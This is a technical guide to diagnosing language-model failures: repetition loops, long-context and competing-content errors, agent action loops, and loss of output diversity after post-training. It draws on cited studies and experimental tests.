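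Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, asked whether the training data are enough to predict a model's behavior. The study covers 17 existing models. Each model starts from two random tokens and repeatedly adds its most probable next token, with only the latest two tokens as input at each step. The measure is the share of 96 starts that end with one token repeating forever.

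Several of the models were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. The share was 43% for Pythia-160M but 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size and the same general design. The difference persisted in larger versions of both. Most models in the two families tended to produce the newline character, but the Pythia models kept repeating it, while the GPT-Neo models went on to produce other text. The training text and the model's size therefore do not fully determine this behavior.

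This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding. They changed only a model's training data, so that change explains the difference in output. Vera Zúñiga compared finished models, which also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and order of data. Two people on the same diet may weigh different amounts, but changing the diet could still affect them both. Vera Zúñiga also notes this limit of observational studies.

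The two studies also measure different things. The census uses a two-token context and no prompt. With a 16-token context, the measured share fell to zero on four of six models, so it is unclear how well the census predicts loops in ordinary use.

Pythia models trained with and without near-duplicate documents showed almost no difference, 46% against 43%. But the deduplicated collection was smaller, so those models were trained on much of it twice, which reintroduced some of the repetition. Together, the studies suggest that repetitive data encourage loops and that other features of a model affect how strongly.

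### Loops after pruning

Developers sometimes *prune* a model, or remove some of its weights, so that it needs less computing power to run. Lee and colleagues pruned a Llama model in two ways and then fine-tuned it on the Alpaca dataset to restore lost performance.

| Model | Looping with top-p at 0.9 | Looping with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Parts of each layer removed | 12.4% | 63.1% |
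| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

They warn that this can happen even when perplexity and accuracy hardly change, so a developer who checks only those scores could miss it. They argue that pruning makes loops easier to enter and harder to leave. A pruned model gives some probability to tokens that the original almost ruled out, and these may lead into a loop. It also tends to make one continuation clearly the most probable where the original had several good ones nearly tied, which leaves fewer ways out of the loop.

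An engineer can test for this by running the original and pruned models with the same prompts and sampler, then comparing how many responses start to loop. To compare how persistent loops are once they start, the engineer can give both models the same loop and calculate the probability that each continues it.

Further training can reduce looping too. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (*DharmaOCR*, 2026) trained models to transcribe scanned documents, using looping transcriptions as the rejected answers in preference optimization. This reduced the rate of looping by up to 87.6%, and the two models they released looped on 0.4% and 0.2% of the benchmark. Changing the weights can therefore prevent loops, but this result does not show what originally caused them.

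### Loops that begin with the prompt

Some tasks tend to make many models loop. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 prompts that includes long division, square roots to many digits, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. A 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of these prompts but only 7% of AIME 2025 problems. The prompts also included an instruction not to skip any steps, which may have encouraged repetition.

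The loops repeated either digits or statements. Repeated digits were common in every type of model, perhaps because a calculation that produces a long run of zeros already resembles a loop. Repeated statements were common in reasoning models but rare in the others.

Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. This may be partly because Duan and colleagues combined the two kinds of loop. As the Qwen3 models grew from 8B to 14B and 32B, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 5.4% and 4.3%, while number loops rose from 18.9% to 22.0% and 26.4%, so the total hardly changed. Statement loops also became less frequent with size in the distilled Qwen models. The AIME results are about reasoning in words, so comparing them with the statement loops is reasonable.

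Duan and colleagues also saw no link between distillation and looping, and they point to a distilled 8B model that looped relatively little. That model is still consistent with Pipis and colleagues' explanation, which predicts loops when a student model has learned its teacher's behavior badly.

Studies of models' internals suggest that loops can arise in more than one way. Many models have *induction heads*, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it. This helps a model copy a name or continue a pattern, but it can also sustain a loop. Hiraoka and Inui found a different component, *repetition neurons*, by comparing neuron activity in the 30 tokens before and after a loop began. Switching these neurons off reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching them on in normal text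 caused more loops than switching on random neurons. In one example, the model finished its sentence before it began to copy earlier text. Repetition neurons were often in different layers from the induction heads, and most loops still occurred with the neurons switched off, so neither component is likely to explain every loop.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that a model started by itself with loops that the prompt had started. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written texts and used greedy decoding. About 82% of the outputs looped. They then made a second set of prompts, each containing two copies of a phrase that the model had repeated. Both sets led to the same repeated text, but the model produced it differently:

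- In natural loops, the model was confident from the first repetition, and many attention heads contributed a little. In prompted loops, its confidence was low after one copy and rose sharply after the second, and a few heads did most of the work.
- With several copies already in the context, top-p sampling often changed the wording of natural loops. Prompted loops usually kept the same wording, even at high thresholds.

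Two attention heads were active in both conditions. In natural loops, they reached full strength only once the context contained two copies, which suggests that a natural loop gradually turns into ordinary copying. The differences were smaller in a 70-million-parameter model, and Mahaut and Franzon ran their largest model at reduced precision, so these patterns are not yet a reliable test for other models. They do suggest examining the first two copies of a loop, because later copying obscures how the loop began.

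## Testing whether the context is the cause

A prompt can lead a model into a loop, but the context can also cause less obvious faults. The model may overlook an instruction, fail a question it can normally answer, or redo work it has already finished. These are context failures only if replacing the context removes them.

Suppose an assistant has read a long contract and discussed it with a user for an hour. The contract sets a 30-day notice period, but the assistant now says it is 60 days. The quickest test is to open a new conversation, paste in the relevant clause and ask again, with the same model, hidden instructions and sampler settings. If most answers were wrong in the long conversation and 20 out of 20 are right in the new test, something about the long context caused the error. If most are still wrong, the long context isn't necessary for the fault, and the weights, settings or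 software are more likely causes. A new conversation may also reach a different server, though, so the answers can improve because the test avoided a routing fault.

This test changes the length, the content, the position of the clause and the earlier replies all at once. Further tests can show which of these changes mattered.

### Four causes and their signatures

| Cause | Signature |
|---|---|
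| The software cut off part of the input | The model answers as if the missing text had never existed. The fault begins at an exact token count, and repeating the missing text near the end fixes it. |
| The input is longer than those the model trained on | Answers break down at about the same length whatever the text says, even on easy tasks. |
| The input fits, but the model uses it badly | The model can often quote the relevant passage but still answers wrongly. The damage depends on the task and the surrounding text. |
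| The context contains the model's own errors or repetitions | An earlier mistake, phrase or action comes back, sometimes in a short conversation. Replacing the model's replies removes it. |

The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, and it usually has to hold the reply as well as the input. Some programs reject an input that is too long, while others silently drop part of it, often the oldest turns. If you can't print the tokens the model received, you can put a made-up word on the first line and ask the model to repeat it as you lengthen the input. If the program is cutting off the start, the model might always repeat the word at 8,000 tokens and never at 8,200. If the program also reserves room for the reply, raising the reply limit by 1,000 tokens will make the cutoff come 1,000 tokens earlier. A fault in the model's weights would not cause that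 shift.

Position limits are harder to identify. Many models use *rotary position embedding* (RoPE), which rotates parts of a token's internal vectors by angles proportional to its position. An input longer than any in training contains distances between tokens that were absent from the model's training. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, give this as one reason for a sudden drop in Qwen2.5-7B's reading comprehension. Its F1 score, which measures how well an answer matches the correct one, fell from 0.556 at 40% of a 131,072-token window to 0.302 at 50%. They calculate that a rotation of 0.0001 radians per token completes a full circle after 2π/0.0001, or about 62,800 tokens, which is 48% of the window.

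The match is suggestive, but RoPE uses many rotation speeds at once, so a full circle at one speed does not make two positions indistinguishable. Wang and colleagues did not change the encoding to see whether the drop moved, and they used different texts at different lengths. A better test would pair the same easy question with several kinds of filler. If accuracy always drops at the same length, and the software has not cut off any of the text, a position limit is the likely cause.

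### Changing one part of the context

| Test | If the fault disappears | If the fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in a fresh, short context that contains all the necessary facts | Rules out the weights, sampler and software as sufficient causes on their own | Rules out the long context as a necessary cause |
| Keep the length but replace the filler with neutral text | Rules out length and position limits as sufficient causes | Rules out the content of the filler as a necessary cause |
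| Keep the relevant content but shorten the input | Rules out the relevant content as a sufficient cause | Rules out excessive length as a necessary cause |
| Move the evidence next to the question | Rules out total length as a sufficient cause | Rules out the distance between evidence and question as a necessary cause |
| Replace the model's earlier replies with neutral text of equal length | Rules out the user's messages and the length as sufficient causes | Rules out the content of those replies as a necessary cause |

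If the model answers correctly in the contract example when neutral filler of the same length replaces the real material, length alone did not cause the error. The experimenter can then restore the real material piece by piece to find the cause, which might be an old draft with a 60-day period or an early reply in which the assistant misread the clause.

Moving the evidence can also bring cut-off text back into the window, so it makes sense to check for a cutoff first. Shortening the context has a similar problem, because a summary may leave out the text that caused the fault. Removing irrelevant passages and keeping the rest word for word is safer.

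### Length against competing content

Researchers disagree about whether length is harmful in itself. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question in short problems. Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out the full problem for 970 of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. The model did the copying in a separate run, so the result shows that it could find the text when asked, but not that it used the text properly while solving the problem.

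The researchers replaced the essays with whitespace to remove the distraction. At 30,000 tokens, Llama and Mistral 7B each lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on adding three numbers from a list of 50. When the whitespace came first and the evidence was directly before the question, scores still fell by up to 20 points. The researchers also *masked* the filler, hiding it from the attention mechanism but leaving the other tokens at their original positions. With 30,000 tokens masked, scores fell by 7.9 to 50 points.

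Closed models were less affected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost no points on the addition task with whitespace. On school mathematics at 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points while Gemini gained 6. The figures for Claude are less reliable because the published rows for addition and programming are identical, which suggests a copying error.

By contrast, Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that competing statements reduced accuracy much more than length did. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. The filler was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of competing statements about the codes of various nouns. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly with neutral filler. With competing statements, its accuracy was 11–21%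 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Liu explains this through attention. The share of attention that the evidence receives is

a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ_j exp(s_j))

where s is the attention score of the evidence and s_j is the score of each other token. Suppose the exponential is 1,000 for the evidence and 0.1 for each neutral token. With 1,000 neutral tokens, the evidence still receives 1,000/1,100, or 91%, of the attention. Three rival statements with the same score as the evidence would reduce its share to 25%. In 126,473 trials on five models, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, and the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so this does not prove that attention caused the errors.

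"Competition" here mostly means contradiction. Statements about other nouns had almost no effect, at least in the short contexts where Liu could separate the two effects. The damage came from statements that gave the river a second code, because nothing in the question indicates which code is correct. A reader who trusted two contradictory statements equally would give the intended answer half its normal probability. With one rival statement in a 2,048-token context, the 1.5B model gave it about a quarter of its normal probability. Some of the loss was therefore unavoidable, but the model lost more than an even split would explain.

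| | Du and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and three closed models | Five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights |
| Tasks | Addition, school mathematics, exam questions, programming | Finding a four-digit code |
| Visible filler | Essays or whitespace | Numbers, words, a repeated sentence, or competing statements |
| Effect of length | Losses on most tasks | Almost none with neutral filler, except on one model |

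The two sets of results are compatible. In both, models could retrieve a passage from a long input, and Du and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to reason about it. The disagreement is over masking. In Liu's retrieval task, masking 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered the 1.5B model's score by 46 points, although the same filler did not lower the score when visible. Liu argues that masking does not measure the effect of length, because it creates large gaps between positions that never occur in training.

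Whitespace is not a neutral filler either. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. Testing larger models' reasoning with 30,000 tokens of visible neutral text could settle the question, but neither study includes this experiment. For a diagnosis, it is best to try at least two kinds of ordinary text as filler.

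Shortening the input can help even when the cause of the failure is unclear. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new context containing only that copy. When the original input included about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this method raised accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without filler, accuracy also rose, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a small part of the gain may come from the copying itself.

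In ordinary use, longer contexts usually also contain more competing content. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested models with questions about documents generated from a database of invented facts. When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median loss in accuracy across 26 models was 10.4 percentage points. Losses ranged from 3.2 to 28.3 points, except for one very weak model that improved slightly, probably by chance. The longer contexts contained more documents, which added both text to search and similar facts to confuse. The comparison therefore shows how much accuracy a user might lose, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of competing content.

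The way scores change with context length can still help in choosing what to test next. Qwen3 Next 80B declined gradually, from 93.9% at 32,000 tokens to 87.9% at 128,000 and 82.7% at 200,000. At the same lengths, GLM 4.6 fell from 93.3% to 85.8% and then to 37.7%. A sudden drop like this is a good reason to check for a cutoff or a position limit, although the scores do not show that either occurred.

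Roig also found that long contexts make endless output more common, especially with greedy decoding (temperature 0). Responses rarely ran to the token limit with contexts of 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, nearly every affected model did this most often at temperature 0, and one did so 48 times as often as at temperature 1. A loop that appears only with long documents may therefore require both a long context and a low temperature.

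Useful material in the prompt can also make a model less accurate. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) reports that a small image-reading model's accuracy fell from 94% to 38% as the prompt grew to include 64 correctly labeled examples.

### When the model's own replies cause the fault

A long task can fail even if the context does no harm. A model that gets each step right with probability p has a probability of p^t of completing t steps without an error. At 99% per step, that probability falls below one half after 69 steps. To find out whether the context makes a model worse, the experimenter has to measure the accuracy of each step.

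Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a running total. In each turn, the model looked up a word's value in a list and added it to the total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. The researchers also wrote artificial histories with a controlled share of wrong answers.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which suggests that the length of the context was a cause. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Very large models were almost perfect with a clean history but still got worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning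 did not refer back to those answers.

Similar carryover happens in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when its previous reply was removed from the context.

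A classifier flagged carryover of this kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. For the three most common types, which made up 96 cases, the researchers replaced all the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the answer again. The classifier no longer found the problem in any of the new answers, so length alone had not caused it. But the researchers retested only replies that had already gone wrong, and some of those might have improved on any second attempt. The experiment needed another control in which the model answered again with the original history unchanged.

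Li, Li and colleagues (2026) included this control for some conversations in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They gave five models 627 tasks, either in one message or spread over several turns. Spreading them out lowered each model's average score by 0.14 to 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale. They then replayed the users' messages with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged."

| Comparison | Change in average score |
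|---|---|
| All tasks, compared with the original conversations | +0.027 |
| Tasks that require calling functions | +0.223 |
| Programming tasks | −0.133 |
| Smaller sample, short replacements | +0.069 |
| Same sample, replacements matched in length | +0.068 |
| 40 selected conversations, compared with a new answer from the unchanged history | +0.358 |

Matching the length made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from a shorter history. The last row shows that it did not come only from a second attempt either. However, these were selected conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. The average improvement across all tasks recovered only about a seventh of the loss from spreading a task over several turns. On programming tasks, the earlier replies probably contained work that the model still needed.

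Replacing one reply at a time can identify the harmful ones. Of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 63.7% improved after at least one such replacement. Some of these improvements were probably luck, because each conversation had several chances to improve. When the researchers reran the tests for 60 of the largest effects twice more at temperature 0, only 43 effects had the same direction in all three runs. An engineer who finds a suspicious reply should therefore run both the edited and unedited versions of the conversation several times.

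Text from other sources can also interfere. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested a model that kept a written counter and added one to it at every step. Inserted blocks of text damaged the counter far more than the other work in each step. A fault can therefore affect the information a model carries from turn to turn while its individual steps still look sound.

### Agents that repeat their actions

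An *agent* is a program in which a model chooses an action, such as a search, and reads the result before choosing the next. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on tasks that require many actions, and counted a step as a loop if the agent exactly repeated an earlier action and got the same result.

| History available to the agent | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
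| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Summarized whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Old history cut off | 65.3% | 18.0% |

In one experiment, researchers removed the record of the latest call and its result from 300 agent histories. The agent immediately repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. Deleting earlier turns can therefore cause an agent to repeat its actions, but it can stop a verbatim text loop, because the earlier copies keep the loop going. If restoring the deleted history stops the repetition, the agent was missing a record of its work.

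Missing history caused only some of the loops. Nearly a third of runs contained a loop even with the full history, and in a quarter of the summarized runs the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Further training on pairs of looping and later non-looping actions reduced the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%, so the weights also contributed. With repeated calls blocked, the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block.

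Agents also repeat actions that have visibly failed. In *TIDE* (2026), a small Qwen3 model had a loop rate of 32% in a game about crossing a frozen lake, because it kept trying the same wrong moves. More looping was associated with less improvement during the task, but a difficult task could cause both. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found fewer action loops when the agent's observations contained random errors. This suggests that identical observations may encourage identical actions. An experimenter could test this by rewording the results the agent receives.

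Exact matching misses some of this behavior. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes coding agents that read files in small chunks over many steps, making nearly identical calls. Its filter flags three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. The surrounding program is also worth checking, because *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes endless loops in programs that set no effective limit on turns or retries.

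### Feeding outputs back as inputs

Sometimes the context contains only the model's previous output. Geng and colleagues asked models to rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on. Each step started a new conversation with the same instruction, so each sentence depended only on the one before it.

With greedy decoding, the chains usually fell into short cycles. For example, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". On a deterministic server, once a sentence recurs, the chain repeats everything that followed it the first time.

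With random sampling, a chain can leave such a cycle. The researchers ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 steps at temperature 0.7 on 450 sentences from books, film scripts and news. The chains produced an average of 104 to 163 different sentences, depending on the source. In the last 50 steps, 66% to 76% of the chains were still producing new sentences, while 5% to 11% were down to three or fewer different sentences.

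This resembles model collapse because generated text becomes the next input and errors can build up. In both cases, information about the original can disappear. If a model rewrites both "begin" and "start" as "open", no later step can recover the original word. But variety does not have to fall, and it increases when a model can rewrite one sentence in five equally likely ways.

Model collapse changes a model's weights, but a rephrasing chain does not. If the experimenter gives the same model the original sentence again, with the same settings, each possible rewrite is as likely as it was at the first step. A collapsed model shows damage even when it is given text that no model has rewritten.

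## Testing for diversity lost in post-training

If a server is working correctly with ordinary sampler settings and many new conversations produce nearly the same answer, the sameness comes from the weights. Post-training is the first cause to check, because its purpose is to make some answers more probable than others. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) trained a model with DPO on human preferences and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The model wrote well-formed stories, but it kept giving the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient.

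### How a mild preference becomes a dominant answer

RLHF rewards responses that people prefer, but it also penalizes the model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the checkpoint from before this stage. Training looks for the probabilities π that maximize

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and π_ref is the reference model's distribution. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's responses, and it grows as the two models diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

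π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO aims for the same solution without training a separate reward model.

Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and a share p of raters prefers A. The usual reward model sets the difference between the two rewards to the log-odds of that preference, ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting this into the solution gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

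If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds for A are 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, the formula raises 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. An even split in the reference model therefore becomes about 58 to 1.

| Reference model's probability of A | Raters who prefer A | Probability of A after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 80% | 99.9999% |
| 10% | 60% | 86.5% |
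| 1% | 60% | 37% |

The third row is Slocum and colleagues' example. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the table shows the mild end of the range. The penalty ensures that any answer with some probability in the reference model keeps some after training, but B can still become rare. If B's probability is 1.7%, a set of 16 outputs would miss it entirely about three times out of four.

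These are the probabilities at the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. The amplification can also be useful. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this was probably random error. If the 40% who chose B were mistaken, a model that almost always gives A is better than one that copies their mistakes.

Raters may also push a model toward conventional text even when they have no opinion on the content. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the reward as the true quality of a response plus α ln π_ref(y), so that α measures how much raters favor text a base model finds probable. The optimum then becomes

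π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α and β are equal, γ is 2. Two equally good jokes with probabilities of 30% and 10% in the reference model would then go from a ratio of 3 to 1 to a ratio of 9 to 1 after post-training. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more probable response got a higher score for helpfulness. It usually did, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. But equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or organization, and familiar phrasing may be clearer, so some of the measured bias could be a preference for better writing.

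Reinforcement learning can also favor an answer because it is already common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyzes training that maximizes average reward. In its equation, ln(p_i/p_j) changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j, where p is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20% and earn a reward of 1, while a wrong answer has the remaining 50% and earns 0. Both correct answers are 0.5 above the average, so their terms are 0.15 and 0.10, and the more common one grows relative to the other. If every answer earned the same reward, each a would be zero and the equation would predict no drift, so the researchers' claim that the effect does not depend on unequal rewards is too strong. With a KL penalty, two equally rewarded answers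 would keep their original ratio at the optimum.

SFT can reduce variety even without a reward. If its demonstrations come from one or two similar teachers, a model that learns them perfectly will be as narrow as those teachers. If each prompt has only one demonstration, that example doesn't show that other answers would also have been acceptable.

### Comparing checkpoints

All these mechanisms can operate in the same model, so the main test is to give each successive checkpoint the same prompts, with the same sampler settings, and measure variety after every stage. The prompts should allow many good answers. Base models usually receive plain text and assistants a chat template, so a comparison between them can change the format as well as the weights. Experimenters should run the assistant in both formats to separate the two effects.

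Karouzos and colleagues made this comparison with 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics, code and contested questions. The checkpoints belong to three lineages:

- *Think* models reason before they answer. Their SFT data contain about 2.3 million examples written by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- *Instruct* models answer directly. Their SFT data are about as large but come from more sources, including several GPT models.
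- *RL-Zero* models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in six versions with different rewards.

The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance and averaged over the tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
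| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The sampler cannot explain these losses, because its settings were the same for every checkpoint.

The Think and Instruct models are trained with the same sequence of methods but lose their variety at different points, so neither SFT nor DPO is always the main cause. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In their account, the Think model lost so much variety during SFT that DPO had little left to remove, while the Instruct model still had variety to lose. The comparison is consistent with this explanation but does not isolate the effect of the data, because the two lineages differ in much more than the number of teachers.

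Instruct's SFT stage ends at 62% of the base model's variety, but it starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had only 38%, so the stage raised variety by 24 points. The experimenter therefore needs to know which checkpoint each stage started from. The increase also suggests that further training on broader data can restore some of the variety that earlier training removed.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On CRUXEval, which asks what a program will output, Instruct lost 9% of its diversity at SFT and 63% at DPO. On HumanEval, it lost 73% at SFT and 4% at DPO. On school mathematics, DPO restored 21 points and RL then removed 37. Think's 4-point changes at DPO and RL may be due to chance, since each checkpoint comes from a single training run.

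RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models had not improved much, and a model that has changed little will keep most of its variety. Their accuracy on school mathematics was 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and their stories were about as good as the base model's. The result still counts against the idea that reward maximization quickly destroys variety, because Olmo's developers used no KL penalty in this stage.

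### Separating fewer mistakes from fewer good answers

Losing variety is not always harmful, because much of a base model's variety can come from mistakes, as it did on HumanEval. To find out how much of a loss affects good answers, the experimenter measures the distance twice, once among all outputs (D_a) and once among only the correct ones (D_c). The share of the loss that remains after removing wrong answers is

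(D_c before − D_c after) / (D_a before − D_a after)

Karouzos and colleagues applied this to tasks that a program can check. IFEval contains instructions with verifiable requirements, and MBPP contains basic Python problems.

| | Base | Think | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all outputs | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.153 |
| IFEval, correct outputs | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| MBPP, all outputs | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.202 |
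| MBPP, correct outputs | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.132 |

The paper's text reports that 83.4% of the loss on IFEval and 38% of the loss on MBPP is real narrowing among correct answers. Dividing the averages in the table gives 95% and 65%, and the same calculation for Instruct gives 91% and 62%. The paper does not explain the difference. The real share of the loss is larger on IFEval than on MBPP in both the text and the table, but the MBPP share is below half in the text and above half when calculated from the table.

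A second measure, which counts how many parts of the correct programs' syntax trees differ, supports the higher figure for MBPP. This structural distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think, so the correct programs had become more alike in structure as well as in wording.

Measuring only correct outputs can reveal a loss of diversity even when variety across all outputs rises. One RL-Zero model trained on code got about two-thirds of its HumanEval attempts right, far more than the base model. The distance among all its outputs was slightly higher than the base model's, but the distance among its correct outputs was only 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model.

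D_c requires at least two correct outputs for a prompt, and a weak base model produces those mostly on easy prompts. The two checkpoints may therefore be scored on different problems, which could skew the comparison because easy and hard problems may differ in how many solutions they have. Restricting the comparison to prompts on which both checkpoints give several correct answers avoids this. Comparing equal numbers of correct answers from each checkpoint also helps.

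Losing variety among correct answers makes repeated attempts less useful. On algebra problems, Think with its reasoning suppressed and one RL-Zero model each got about 49% right on the first attempt. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised Think's score by 7 points and the RL-Zero model's by 15. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's.

Stories have no correct answer to filter by, but an experimenter can use human readers or a judge model to apply a quality threshold and compare only the stories that pass. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, a judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, but the stories had become much more alike.

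### What temperature and format can bring back

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but their evidence is narrower than that claim. They varied the temperature only on the base model and tried no prompts designed to produce variety. They tested the assistant mainly by suppressing its reasoning.

On 12 of the 15 tasks, that test supports them. Suppressing the reasoning changed the final Think model's embedding distance by between −0.057 and +0.046. The three summarization tasks are different, although the paper's text overlooks this:

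| Summarization task | Distance: base | Distance: Think | Distance: Think, reasoning suppressed | Win rate against reference summaries: Think, then suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38%, then 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98%, then 50% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96%, then 74% |

On the first two tasks, most of the base model's variety came back without any change to the weights, but the summaries were much worse. Some of the regained variety may therefore come from bad summaries, and filtering by quality would show how much.

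Raising the temperature restores little diversity before the text deteriorates. Still, the online overview *Generative AI mode collapse* exaggerates when it calls temperature useless after post-training. In the two-answer example, if the choice between A and B depends on one token, a temperature of 1.4 reduces odds of 58 to 1 to about 18 to 1, raising B's share from 1.7% to 5%. Restoring the raters' 60–40 split would take a temperature of 10, which the sampler would apply to all the other tokens too. In the earlier example with the sleeping cat, "moon" would become two-thirds as probable as "sofa". Slocum and colleagues saw damage at a temperature of only 1.4, when their DPO model's stories had more varied names but also contained fragments of code and many non-words.

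They therefore changed the training objective so that it controls variety separately from closeness to the reference model. In theory, this acts like a temperature on whole responses instead of single tokens, so it can make a less common story more probable without doing the same for every misspelling in it. In their experiments, it increased variety with much less damage than a high sampling temperature, though quality still declined at extreme settings. Because this method changes the weights, someone who only runs the model can't use it.

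Changing the prompt format sometimes affects diversity more than changing the temperature. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the chat template, at temperature 1. Outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of story openings, removing the template raised the embedding distance from 0.19 to 0.38 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.18 to 0.37 in Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the answers with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while those without it also covered sports, health and politics.

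They also tried two formats between the full template and no structure. One replaced the special tokens with meaningless ones, and the other kept only plain labels for the user and the assistant. Outputs were more varied than with the full template but much less varied than without any structure. The weights were the same throughout, so the format contributed to the loss of variety. Post-training had probably taught the models to answer in a particular way after a template, so the effect depends on both the weights and the context.

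Removing the template is a useful test when an assistant's weights are available but its base model's are not. The outputs need checking because, without a template, a model may continue the request instead of answering it, or fail to stop, and either fault can raise a variety score. In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues found that keeping the format used in training was important for mathematics and for following precise instructions. It may therefore be safe to drop the template for brainstorming but not for other work.

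### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt can also ask for variety directly. Zhang and colleagues' method, *verbalized sampling*, replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. If a model always gives its most probable response, the first request produces the same joke every time, while the second produces a list of five different jokes. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The method works on closed models because it needs no access to their probabilities, and more capable models gained more from it.

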